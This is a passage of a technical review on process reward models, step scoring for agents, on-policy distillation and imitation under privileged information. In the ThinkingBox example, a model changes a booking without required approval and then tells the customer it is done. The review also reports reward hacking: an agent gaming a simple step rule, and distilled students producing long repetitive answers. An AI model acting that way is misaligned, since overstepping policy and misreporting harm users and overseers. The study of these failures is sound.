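Later tests support the complaint about automatic labels. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a mathematical solution or confirm that there is none. Its score, from 0 to 100, is high only if the model finds mistakes without raising many false alarms. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for two PRMs built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels scored 28.9, and the one trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5.

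Noise is only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that a right answer can follow an incorrect step. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) similarly object that a rollout score reflects what comes after the step, which makes the actual error hard to locate. But ProcessBench tests whether steps are correct, so it is a somewhat unfair test of a model trained to predict success. If such a model gives a high score to a mistake the solver can easily repair, ProcessBench counts that score as wrong, even though the model may have predicted the outcome correctly.

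### Learning to judge steps from outcomes

Uesato and colleagues' ORM had learned to check steps without step labels. Fan, Cong and colleagues based a training method, TIPS, on this effect. A language model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the answer is right. It receives a reward of 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. Its step labels don't directly affect the reward, but a model that examines the steps carefully should predict the outcome better.

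| Step judge | Training labels | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollouts and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted only | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus, prompted only | None | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted only | None | 79.4 |
| o1-mini, prompted only | None | 87.9 |

The written reasoning was essential. Training raised the model's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points with reasoning, but a similar model that gave labels without it gained only 0.7 points.

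TIPS made the judge much better at finding mistakes but hardly better at choosing answers. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking picked one of eight solutions to each problem, its average accuracy was 72.8% before TIPS and 73.3% after. Majority vote reached 67.8%, and a perfect judge would have reached 78.1%. For choosing answers, a model that could already reason about solutions needed little further training in judging their steps.

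Fan, Cong and colleagues also derive a lower limit on how much the judge's reasoning must reveal about the steps, in bits of information:

```
information about steps ≥ H(outcome | first reading) − H(error rate) − H(outcome | step labels, first reading)
```

Each H measures uncertainty. Suppose the answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and a first reading gives no hint which. The first term is then 1 bit. If the judge's final prediction is wrong 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. If the step labels fully determine the outcome, the third term is 0, so the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps.

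This supports TIPS less than it may seem to, because a right-or-wrong outcome contains at most 1 bit, so the limit can never exceed 1 bit. A judge could meet it by detecting that some step is wrong without knowing which. Locating a mistake among ten equally likely steps takes another 3.3 bits. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got better at predicting outcomes while its ability to locate mistakes peaked early and then declined.

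The third term also explains why the method works less well for agents. An agent may fail because it never took a necessary action, even if every action it took was reasonable. In a test of finding the first bad step in agents' records, TIPS raised average accuracy by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, but the best of the three trained models reached only 49.1%.

Jia, Fang and colleagues train a PRM from outcomes by assuming that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one step is wrong. Their model estimates the probability of an error after each step and combines these estimates into a prediction for the whole solution, giving the highest estimates the most weight. When they used only the highest estimate, the model's estimates were meaningless until the last step. A weighted average avoided this because every step then influenced the prediction. The assumption fails for the lucky solutions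 in Uesato and colleagues' study, which contain faulty steps but have right answers.

### Step scores for agents

An agent's steps are easier to define than steps of reasoning, since each action and the response to it can count as one. The labels are harder to get. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, point out that an agent cannot take back an email or restore a deleted file in order to try several continuations from the same point. They instead compare a model after reinforcement learning with the version before it:

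```
A(s, a) = β × log( π_after(a|s) / π_before(a|s) )
```

The score is positive if training made the action more likely. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the earlier one. If training has found the best policy under that penalty, the score equals the action's advantage. In practice, training stops before finding that policy, and an action that it wrongly reinforced gets a high score.

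Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, ask a separate model about each step. Their method, DM-PRM, uses Jev, the commercial model that Deußer and colleagues tested as a player. Jev reads the record of an episode and answers a yes/no question for each step, which is roughly whether it made progress towards completing the task. Its answer is a probability p, and the training program converts it into a credit:

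```
credit = (p − average p) / max(standard deviation of p, 0.1)
```

The average and standard deviation cover all steps of the eight attempts at the same task. The program adds a multiple of the credit to the advantage from GRPO. GRPO compares outcomes within the group, so it provides no training signal for a task if all eight attempts fail. All eight failed on 9 of the first 16 tasks in ALFWorld, the text-based household game, and on 14 of 16 in WebShop, where an agent must find and buy a specified product.

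Fan, Zheng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with and without the credit. They also added the credit to GiGPO and GraphGPO, which make better use of outcomes by comparing what happened after different attempts reached the same situation.

| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with Jev | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
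| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO with Jev | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with Jev | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

Jev's credit raised success in every case and cost less than $20 per ALFWorld run. But the gain was much smaller for methods that already drew more information from outcomes. GraphGPO improved by only 2.1 points on WebShop, which is within the variation between runs. Much of GRPO's disadvantage therefore came from its crude use of outcomes.

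Jev was a useful grader without being strong at the tasks itself. In Deußer and colleagues' test, it finished only 35.1% of ALFWorld tasks, far fewer than the agents that trained on its scores. Its scores were still useful partly because grading is easier than doing the tasks. Jev could read the complete record before it answered, including what the agent found later.

The record given to Jev also included whether the episode had succeeded, so its scores might simply reflect the outcome. Fan, Zheng and colleagues checked this in ALFWorld and found that the kind of step explained 39% of the variation in scores, while the outcome explained 7%. Actions that had no effect scored equally low in successful and failed episodes. Scores also differed between steps in groups where all eight attempts failed, and the outcome could not have caused those differences because it was the same for every attempt.

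The evidence does not extend to WebShop. The question used there included explicit instructions for Jev to use the ending and to treat the purchased product as the right one if the episode had succeeded. In one pair of attempts at the same task, the purchase scored above 0.9 in the successful attempt and below 0.1 in the failed one. Such a score can still help decide which steps deserve credit or blame, but it is not a judgement of the decision independent of the outcome. The published ablations do not include the direct test, which would be to train with the ending hidden from Jev.

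Even sensible step scores can teach the wrong behaviour. Untrained agents in WebShop usually bought the wrong product, so purchases averaged a score of 0.08, compared with 0.46 for searches. When the program compared each step's score with the average for all steps, it rewarded searching and discouraged buying. Within three rounds of training, purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 episodes, even though an agent must buy something to succeed. Fan, Zheng and colleagues solved this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches.

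They also replaced Jev with a simple rule that gave 1 to any valid action that had an effect and was not a repetition, and 0 to the rest. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule but did not advance the task. After 60 rounds it completed 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% with Jev's scores. Training with the rule was therefore worse than training with no step scores, which supports DeepSeek's worry about reward hacking. Jev's scores held up better, but the main runs lasted only 150 rounds with a small agent, and a more capable one might find weaknesses in them.

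### Checking outcomes more thoroughly

Developers can also improve the outcome grade. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents ThinkingBox, a simulated workplace where agents handle requests such as refunds, insurance claims and booking changes. When an episode ends, a program checks the database and gives the agent a reward of 1 only if it finds every required change and no forbidden or unnecessary ones. The program gives no reward for individual steps and accepts any sequence of actions that leaves the right records.

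*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a Microsoft post, describes a traveller who asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. Qwen3.8-27B changed the booking without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, then told the traveller that everything was done. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, with only the database checks as a reward, the model left the booking unchanged in all 20 attempts. The number of the benchmark's 507 tasks that it completed correctly in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107.

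This measure is demanding because an agent that succeeds on 90% of its attempts at a task passes all 20 only 12% of the time. The hotel example also shows that an outcome reward can teach an agent to follow a procedure if breaking it can be detected in the final records.

The two agents' success rates before training help explain why one learned well from outcomes alone while the other needed step scores. Qwen3.8-27B started at 51.7% on its benchmark. At that rate, eight attempts at a typical task would almost always include both successes and failures, which GRPO needs. The small model in the DM-PRM study started at 7.6% in ALFWorld and 4.4% in WebShop, so most of its groups of attempts contained no success to learn from.

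Database checks still miss faults that don't affect the records. An agent that correctly guesses a customer's account number produces the same records as one that looked it up, so both receive full reward.

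## Grading every token with a stronger model

DeepSeek gave up on process reward models for R1 partly because it could not define a reasoning step or get reliable labels for one. On-policy distillation avoids both problems. It treats every token (a word or part of a word) as a step and scores it using the probabilities of a stronger model, called the teacher. The model in training is called the student. DeepSeek-V4 was among the later models trained with this method.

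### How the score works

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes the procedure, which repeats four steps.

1. The student writes an answer to a training question.
2. The teacher reads the answer and gives, for each token, the probability that it would have written that token after the same preceding text. It writes nothing itself, so this takes a single pass.
3. The training program computes a score for each token from the two models' probabilities.
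4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

The score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's:

```
score = log( π_teacher(token | text so far) / π_student(token | text so far) )
```

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the student gives it 0.10, the score is log 3, or about +1.1. If the teacher gives it 0.01 and the student gives it 0.50, the score is about −3.9. As in DAgger, the teacher judges situations that the student has reached. Each token's update depends only on that token's score, not on what the token leads to later, which is why *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls this form of the method myopic.

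The scores are closely related to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

```
KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_a P(a) × log( P(a) / Q(a) )
```

KL divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q can change its value. Reverse KL uses the student as P, so it averages over the tokens the student tends to write. Forward KL uses the teacher as P, so it averages over the teacher's tokens. The student's average score is the negative of the reverse KL, so it can never be above zero.

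Suppose a sentence could continue with A, B or C, and C is a mistake. The teacher would choose A and B about equally often and almost never choose C. One student nearly always chooses A, and another chooses almost evenly among all three.

| Model | A | B | C | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
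| Broad student | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.35 |

Reverse KL favors the narrow student because the broad one makes the mistake a third of the time, while forward KL favors the broad student because the narrow one hardly ever writes B. Ordinary distillation, which trains the student on text the teacher wrote, minimizes forward KL. On-policy distillation usually minimizes reverse KL, so it tends to teach the student one of the teacher's habits instead of all of them.

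### Cost and accuracy

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both runs began with the same 8-billion-parameter student, which had already trained on teachers' answers. The table shows results on AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Problems solved at least once in 64 tries (2024, 2025) | GPU hours |
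|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting student | 55.0% | 42.8% | 90.0%, 83.3% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 90.0%, 83.3% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 93.3%, 86.7% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results with a tenth of the computing time. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same sequence for Qwen3's smaller vision models. The students first trained on teachers' answers, and then teachers scored the students' own answers.

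Thinking Machines also directly compared how fast models learn through reinforcement learning and distillation. It trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a copy of the model from before that training. The copy matched its teacher in 7 to 10 times fewer training steps and with 50 to 100 times less computation. Reinforcement learning gives one grade to an answer of perhaps thousands of tokens, while the teacher grades every token. But this teacher had learned from outcomes, and distillation needed less computation because reinforcement learning had already found a good strategy for the student to copy.

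The advantage varies by task. In *When to Follow the Teacher*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) compared forward-KL distillation with GRPO, which learns from outcomes, for training a 1.7-billion-parameter student. Distillation reached 32.1% on AIME 2024, and GRPO reached 22.3%. On HumanEval, a coding test, the two were about equal, at 71.3% and 71.8%.

Several large developers have adopted the method. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 alongside Qwen3, and *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds MiMo and GLM-5. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) uses DeepSeek-V4 as its main example of the computing systems that teacher scoring requires.

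### Likely tokens and good decisions

A token's score measures how likely the teacher is to produce that token, whereas a chess engine estimates how a move affects the result. It is therefore misleading to compare the teacher, as Thinking Machines does, to a chess website that labels each move on a scale from blunder to brilliant. Suppose the student gives "So" a probability of 0.50 and begins a sentence with it, but the teacher nearly always writes "Therefore" and gives "So" only 0.01. "So" then scores −3.9, even though it doesn't make the answer worse.

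For agents, a developer can avoid penalizing differences in wording by comparing whole actions. *ActionOPD* (2026) trains a student to choose the same tool call or message to the user as the teacher, however the student phrases it. This raised the students' average scores across four benchmarks by 3.3 to 6.9 percentage points, and it works with teachers that do not reveal their probabilities. The method still rewards agreement with the teacher regardless of how the action affects the result.

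A bad decision can also get a good score. Thinking Machines gives the example of a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because the cubes melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher, which solves this problem correctly on its own, gave low scores to the tokens that began the misguided phrases. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text. Decision loss would count that answer as a serious error, since the student could still have written the right one.

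Matching the teacher does guarantee good results if the match is close enough. The KL divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality,

```
| success rate of student − success rate of teacher | ≤ √( KL for the whole answer / 2 )
```

If the divergence for the whole answer is 0.02, the student's and teacher's success rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. But an answer of 5,000 tokens with an average divergence of 0.01 per token has a total divergence of 50, which is too large for the inequality to limit the difference. Students also tend to stay far from their teachers. In one experiment in *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the divergence had fallen by only about 20% when the student stopped improving. The student's quality therefore depends on which of its behaviors the scores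 reinforce during training.

### What successful students learn

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* that the teacher acts as a reward model, making some of the student's existing answers more likely and others less likely. They studied two student-teacher pairs in which distillation succeeded and one in which it failed. In the successful pairs, the student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and each teacher was a version of that same model after reinforcement learning. With one of these teachers, JustRL-1.5B, the student's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%.

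Cui and colleagues collected 256 answers to each problem from before and after training to find out whether the students could now solve problems they couldn't solve before. This many answers can still miss a rare success. A student with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each try has only a 23% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries, but a 64% chance in 1,024.

In ten cases across the two pairs, the trained student had solved a problem that the original student had not. The researchers drew 768 more answers from the original student for these cases and checked solutions by hand. The original student solved seven of the problems in the extra answers. It had already solved two others, but the automatic checker had missed the solutions. In the last case, the trained student had reached the right number through invalid reasoning, which left no problem that only a trained student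 could solve.

This check deliberately gave extra tries only to the original student. It solved 73 problems, compared with 65 and 63 for the two trained students, but the extra tries exaggerate the difference. The conclusion that training added no newly solvable problems is more secure, though it understates the method's usefulness, because a student that needs hundreds of tries to solve a problem is of little practical use. Across the problems the original student could solve, training with JustRL as the teacher raised the success rate by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with improvement on 90.6% of them.

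The result does not hold for every task. Ge and colleagues tested eight pairs of models, and accuracy on a single try rose in all of them. They also measured the share of problems solved at least once in many tries (1,024 in most cases, hundreds in the others). That share fell in three of the four mathematics pairs, in one case from 73.3% to 65.4%. It rose in both coding pairs and both factual question-answering pairs, with the largest increase, from 52.3% to 70.1%, in coding. In the Qwen3 comparison, the share solved within 64 tries also rose, but only by one problem out of 30 in each year.

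Single-try accuracy can rise while this share falls, because a teacher's scores may help on some problems and hurt on others. Suppose training raises a student's success rate from 50% to 80% on one problem and lowers it from 1% to 0.1% on another. The student's average single-try accuracy rises from 25.5% to about 40%, but the share of the two problems it can expect to solve with 256 tries falls from 96% to 61%.

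### Rewarding text the teacher would not write

In the failed pair, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Cui and colleagues found that almost every answer from the trained student reached the length limit of about 8,000 tokens.

| Model | Accuracy | Answers at the length limit | Severely repetitive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
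| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

Accuracy rose slightly, and the training curves looked as smooth as in a successful run. The cause was already visible in the student's answers from before training. When the researchers sorted those answers by the teacher's average score per token, the highest-scoring ones were unusually long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. In the JustRL pair, the highest-scoring answers were shorter and more often correct.

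Repetition probably scores well because it is predictable. Once a passage has repeated several times, both models assign high probability to another repeat, so each further token scores close to zero. A real attempt at the problem has a lower average score because it contains many tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. The teacher rarely produces such loops itself, but it assigns high probability to continuing one that the student has started.

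This is reward hacking. Thinking Machines had called reverse KL "unhackable" because a low divergence always means the student's behaviour is likely under the teacher, but bad text can also be likely under the teacher when it follows other bad text. Giving each token credit for what comes after it does not reliably solve the problem. Song and Zheng report that MiniLLM, an earlier method that did so, needed further safeguards because students could reduce the divergence by learning to give repetitive, short or meaningless answers.

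Cui and colleagues tried two remedies. They excluded answers that hit the length limit, which left only about 10% of answers in use but raised average accuracy on four competitions from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting with a student that had already trained on the teacher's answers raised it to 16.4%, though this student was also stronger from the start. Both remedies limit how often the student produces, or learns from, text that the teacher scores wrongly, but they don't correct the scores. Developers can check for this problem before training by having the teacher score a sample of the student's answers and reading the highest-scoring ones.

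### When a stronger teacher does not help

Larger teachers barely improved the student in the failed pair, which reached 10.2%, 10.4% and 10.5% with teachers of 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. Researchers call the difference between what a teacher can do and what its student can learn from it the capacity gap. Song and Zheng describe a study of ordinary distillation in which making the teacher stronger improved students of a given size up to a point, then made them worse. The best teacher also changed with the amount of training data, so the gap depends on more than the student's size.

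A student that moves only part of the way towards a better teacher can get worse, like an agent that plays a chess engine's sacrifices but can't follow them up. If the teacher's scores lead the student to use a harder method more often before it can carry it out, the student may solve fewer problems.

Sabbaghi and colleagues measured how often replacing a single token with a teacher model's choice helps a student model. In each of 512 answers, they replaced the token where the two models disagreed most with the teacher's preferred token and let the student finish. This turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%. The teacher's strongest corrections therefore didn't help this student on average, although they might have helped a student that had learned the rest of the teacher's method.

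Factors other than size can also cause problems. Li and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter student once with JustRL as the teacher and once with R1-Distill-7B, a larger and slightly stronger model. The student closed more than 80% of the accuracy gap between itself and JustRL, but it did not improve when trained with R1-Distill-7B.

In the next experiment, JustRL was the student. When its earlier version was the teacher, JustRL lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. When R1-Distill-7B was the teacher, JustRL declined to about the same level, even though this teacher scored higher than JustRL on the benchmarks. The student had copied the teacher's way of reasoning without acquiring the extra ability that made it work for the larger model.

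When one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the failed teacher, R1-Distill-7B, still gives the correct one a higher average score 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL. Two references can therefore rank finished answers about equally well even though one is much worse for training.

One reason may be that the teacher, JustRL, is the student after reinforcement learning, so at the start of distillation each score compares the same model before and after that training. Oh and colleagues used this comparison to estimate an action's advantage. A high score means that training made the token more likely because it tended to lead to right answers. Scores from an unrelated teacher also reflect differences in style and ability.

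### Following a mistake and recognizing it

Even a suitable teacher becomes less reliable after the student makes a mistake. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests this by cutting off a student's answers at different points and having the teacher finish them. The student was Qwen3-1.7B and the teacher was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The main test used 85 wrong answers to problems the teacher could usually solve.

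The teacher's solutions were correct 82% of the time when it started from scratch, but only 29% of the time when it continued from about seven-eighths of the way through the student's wrong answer. The share that ended with the student's own wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. Length did not cause the drop, because the teacher's success rate stayed at or above 93% when it continued from correct answers. During training, about a third of all tokens came at points from which the teacher would have succeeded less than 20% of the time.

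Students therefore often learn little from later tokens. In *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation*, a student trained on scores for only the first 30% of each answer did about as well as one trained on scores for the whole answer, while a student trained on only the last 30% learned almost nothing. Li and colleagues found that, in very long answers, letting the teacher take over after 1,000 tokens raised accuracy by 37 percentage points, but letting it take over after 16,000 tokens raised accuracy by only 2. This is a concern for agents, whose tasks can run much longer than a mathematics problem.

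The same teacher was much better at pointing out mistakes than at avoiding them. It listed errors in the student's partial solutions without seeing the correct answer, and another model with access to the answer checked the list. Between 73% and 81% of the reported errors were real, whether or not the teacher could still have finished the solution correctly. These percentages don't account for errors the teacher missed, and they count consequences of an earlier mistake as real errors.

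The critique-guided method, CriticOPD, uses these criticisms in training. When the student gets a problem wrong, the teacher reads its answer with the correct result and lists the errors, with a short fix for each. The student keeps its text up to the last error and writes a new ending using the criticism. The teacher, which also sees the criticism, scores that ending. The student then trains on the new ending without seeing the criticism, so that it learns to recover without help.

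Giving the teacher the criticism makes its scores far more informative. At 132 points where the student had made an error, the researchers compared a passage that corrected the error with one that continued it. The correction scored 0.24 per token higher under ordinary scoring and 1.47 higher when the teacher had the criticism. The new method averaged 54.7% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.1% for ordinary on-policy distillation.

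The details of the criticism may matter less than where the student restarts. When the student restarted from the last error the teacher had found but saw only a generic message instead of the criticism and the answer, accuracy was still 53.1%, which preserved about two-thirds of the gain. Showing the student the correct answer without the criticism lowered accuracy to 48.7%, below ordinary distillation, probably because it learned to state the answer without deriving it.

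A strong model's token probabilities can conflict with its written criticism of the same decision. The probabilities predict how the text will continue, and after a mistake it often continues with the same faulty reasoning. When asked for a criticism, the model checks whether the reasoning is right. Token scores are therefore most useful before the first serious error, and a written criticism is the better guide after it. The criticism still has to come from a model that understands the task. GPT-5.4 judged chess moves poorly until it could consult an engine, and about a quarter of the errors that Qwen3-4B-Instruct reported in mathematics were not errors.

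## References that know more than the agent

A reference that is no more skilled than the agent can still be stronger if it has privileged information, meaning information the agent won't have when it acts. A bridge solver sees all four hands, while a player sees two. A robot can learn in simulation from a planner that has the complete map. In language-model training, the teacher may have the correct answer, and anyone who grades an agent's work afterwards knows how it ended, as Jev did in DM-PRM.

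References with more information than the agent often take little effort to build, because the extra information makes the problem easy. But the best action given that information can be a bad decision for an agent without it.

### The imitation gap

Suppose an agent can open one of three doors or take a safe payment of 1. One door, chosen at random, pays 10, and the other two cost 10 each. The reference knows which door pays, so it opens that door and earns 10 every time. An agent trained to copy it sees each door opened a third of the time and never sees the payment taken. It learns to open a door at random, which earns (10 − 10 − 10)/3, or about −3.3, on average. Given the agent's information, the best decision is to take the safe payment.

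Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, use a similar puzzle. They call the difference between the reference's policy and the policy its imitator learns the imitation gap. They prove that a perfect imitator learns the reference's average behaviour across all the situations that look the same to it:

```
π_agent(a | o) = average of π_ref(a | s) over all situations s that look like o
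```

In another of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and it can see only a short distance. The reference walks straight to the goal, while the imitator steps left or right at random until it sees one of the ends. If the goal is 10 steps away and the agent can see one step ahead, the reference needs 10 steps. An agent that walks to one end, and turns back if the goal isn't there, needs an average of 19 steps, compared with 91 for the imitator.

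A privileged reference can still rank agents fairly if the grader uses its values instead of its choices. In the door example, taking the safe payment never matches the reference's choice, while a random guess matches it a third of the time, so grading by agreement favours guessing. But the payment has a decision loss of 9 and a guess has an average loss of 13.3, and the difference of 4.3 is how much more the payment earns on average. By the performance difference lemma, the difference between two agents' total losses, averaged over many complete games, also equals the difference in their average earnings. A loss on a single decision doesn't show that the agent made a mistake, however, because no agent without the reference's information could lose less than 9 on average in the door example.

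Hindsight grading has the same problem. Suppose an agent spends a minute testing a backup before it deletes a database. If one backup in twenty is faulty and losing the database would mean losing a day of work, the test is clearly worthwhile. But a reviewer who knows how each case ended will call the test a waste of time in 19 cases out of 20. An agent that learns from the most common verdict will stop testing, while one that learns from the average time lost will keep testing, because the day saved by catching the faulty backup outweighs the 19 minutes spent testing good ones.

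### When the gap closes

The gap disappears if the agent can work out from its own observations what the reference would do. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study tasks in which a hidden fact stays fixed while the agent gathers evidence about it. They prove that the agent can eventually match the reference's average result per step if its history reveals the hidden fact, it can recover from early mistakes, and it trains in situations that it reaches itself. The door puzzle fails the first condition because the agent has to choose before it learns anything.

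To show why the agent needs to train in its own situations, Swamy and colleagues had agents repeatedly choose among five options, one of which was right. After each choice, the agent received feedback that was sometimes wrong. Agents trained on recordings of the reference often repeated their first choice forever. In those cases, they did no better than chance even after 2,000 steps.

The reference's choices, unlike the agent's own, are evidence about the hidden fact. Suppose there are five options, the reference picks the right one 90% of the time, and feedback is correct 80% of the time. If the agent tries an option and gets negative feedback, it should divide the odds of that option against any other by 4. But if it treats its own choice as if the reference had made it, it also multiplies those odds by 36 (0.9 divided by 0.1/4). The odds then rise ninefold despite the negative feedback.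 Training the agent on its own choices teaches it not to count them as evidence.

Some robot tasks nearly meet the conditions. In *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning*, Choudhury, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2017) trained robots to imitate a planner that had the whole map. An exploring robot learns about its surroundings as it moves, so it can often tell what the planner would do next. The trained robots collected up to 39% more information than the leading rules of thumb. According to the paper's analysis, a robot trained this way acts as if it considered every map that fits its observations and chose the action with the best average value. Bridge researchers had already found a flaw in this kind of averaging.

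### Bridge with all four hands visible

In bridge, the declarer plays her own hand and her partner's, which lies face up, against two defenders whose cards she can't see. A "double-dummy" solver is given all four hands and calculates the result of perfect play. Ginsberg's program GIB, described in *GIB* (2011), used such a solver to choose cards. It usually dealt the hidden cards in 50 random ways that were consistent with the bidding and the play so far. The solver scored each candidate card in every deal, and GIB played the card with the highest total.

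These values assume that the declarer will see every card from the next turn on. In one example, the contract depends on which defender holds a queen. The declarer can play as if one defender has the queen or as if the other does, and each plan works half the time. A third plan postpones the guess, and a fourth works wherever the queen is. The solver counts the third plan as a certain success because it assumes the declarer will know where the queen is by then. GIB therefore chose at random between the third and fourth plans, even though the third still ends in a guess.

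The door puzzle shows the same flaw if the agent has two more options. It can pay 2 to look behind the doors, or it can postpone the choice without looking.

| Option | Reference's average value | What the agent can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Open a door at random | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Take the safe payment | 1 | 1 |
| Pay 2 to look, then choose | 8 | 8 |
| Postpone, then choose without looking | 10 | 1 |

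An agent that follows the averages will postpone and never give up anything to look. Bridge programs that average over deals likewise never play a card to gain information.

*Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (Frank and Basin, 1996) showed that methods that solve sampled deals must play suboptimally however many deals they sample, and traced this to two separate causes. One, which later researchers call strategy fusion, is that the solver can play a different card in each deal, while the declarer has to choose one card for all of them. *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) gives the example of a declarer who holds every important card in a suit except the queen. The solver has the queen's location in every deal, so it always takes all four tricks, while a real declarer has about a 50% chance of taking them.

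The other cause is non-locality, which means that the best play at one point can depend on what would happen elsewhere in the game. Suppose three deals are equally likely, and a defender who knows which one is real can steer play into position X or Y. In Y, the declarer wins only on deal 1. In X, she can play a card that wins on deal 1 or another that wins on deals 2 and 3. The second card looks better if she considers X alone. But if she plans to play it, the defender will choose X on deal 1 and Y on the others, and she will always lose. If she plans to play the first card, she still wins on deal 1.

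*Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998) reports that averaging over deals solved 66% of a large set of bridge problems. The best alternative it tested solved over 95% and exposed five errors in the expert text that supplied the problems. Averaging is still a strong method in practice. The program GIB, which uses it, solved 100 of 180 problems in a commercial test, compared with 33 for its rival Bridge Baron. The paper *GIB* rates the program's card play as roughly equal to a human expert's. *Optimizing αμ* (2021) rates the best programs, which still averaged over deals, lower, closer to good amateurs.

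Bridge players also use the solver to grade each other. In *The USBF Women's Final*, Mackinnon repeats the usual warning against judging an expert's play on a single hand this way, but considers the results informative over many hands. An expert pair may miss one makeable contract because of a wrong guess, but missing several is open to criticism. Even over many hands, the results are imperfect because the solver assumes that the defenders see every card too. In one of Cazenave and Ventos's hands, the solver throws away a king because the ace would always beat it. A real defender might not play the ace in time, which would let the king win a trick.

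### Models that grade themselves

In 2026, researchers began to train language models with copies of themselves that have privileged information. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews this work. In the standard method, on-policy self-distillation, the student sees a mathematics problem and writes up to 1,024 tokens of an answer. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model that has also read a worked solution. The student then trains to match the teacher's token probabilities, as in on-policy distillation but without a larger model. In a related method, SDPO, the teacher reads feedback such as error messages from running the student's code, so it grades the code in hindsight.

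The first results were promising. Robert and Qader report that Qwen3-1.7B rose from 36.7% on AIME 2025 to a peak of 43.9% within 50 training steps, though its final score was 41.1%. The method matched or beat GRPO, which used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens per problem. Scores on a competition with 30 problems are noisy, however, and Robert and Qader cite differences of up to 15 points between random seeds.

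The student faces the same limit as the agent in front of the doors. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* that the student can at best learn the teacher's probabilities averaged over all the solutions the teacher might have read. The remaining training loss equals the information that the teacher's choices carry about the hidden solution. In the door puzzle, this loss is log 3, or about 1.1, and training cannot reduce it.

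### What the solution adds

Hossain and colleagues also measured how much the solution helps the teacher. They cut off the student's answers at different points and had the same model, Qwen3-1.7B, finish them with different information. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer.

| Information given to the model | Finishing wrong answers | Finishing right answers |
|---|---|---|
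| None (the student) | 37% | 95% |
| Worked solution | 77% | 99% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 98% |
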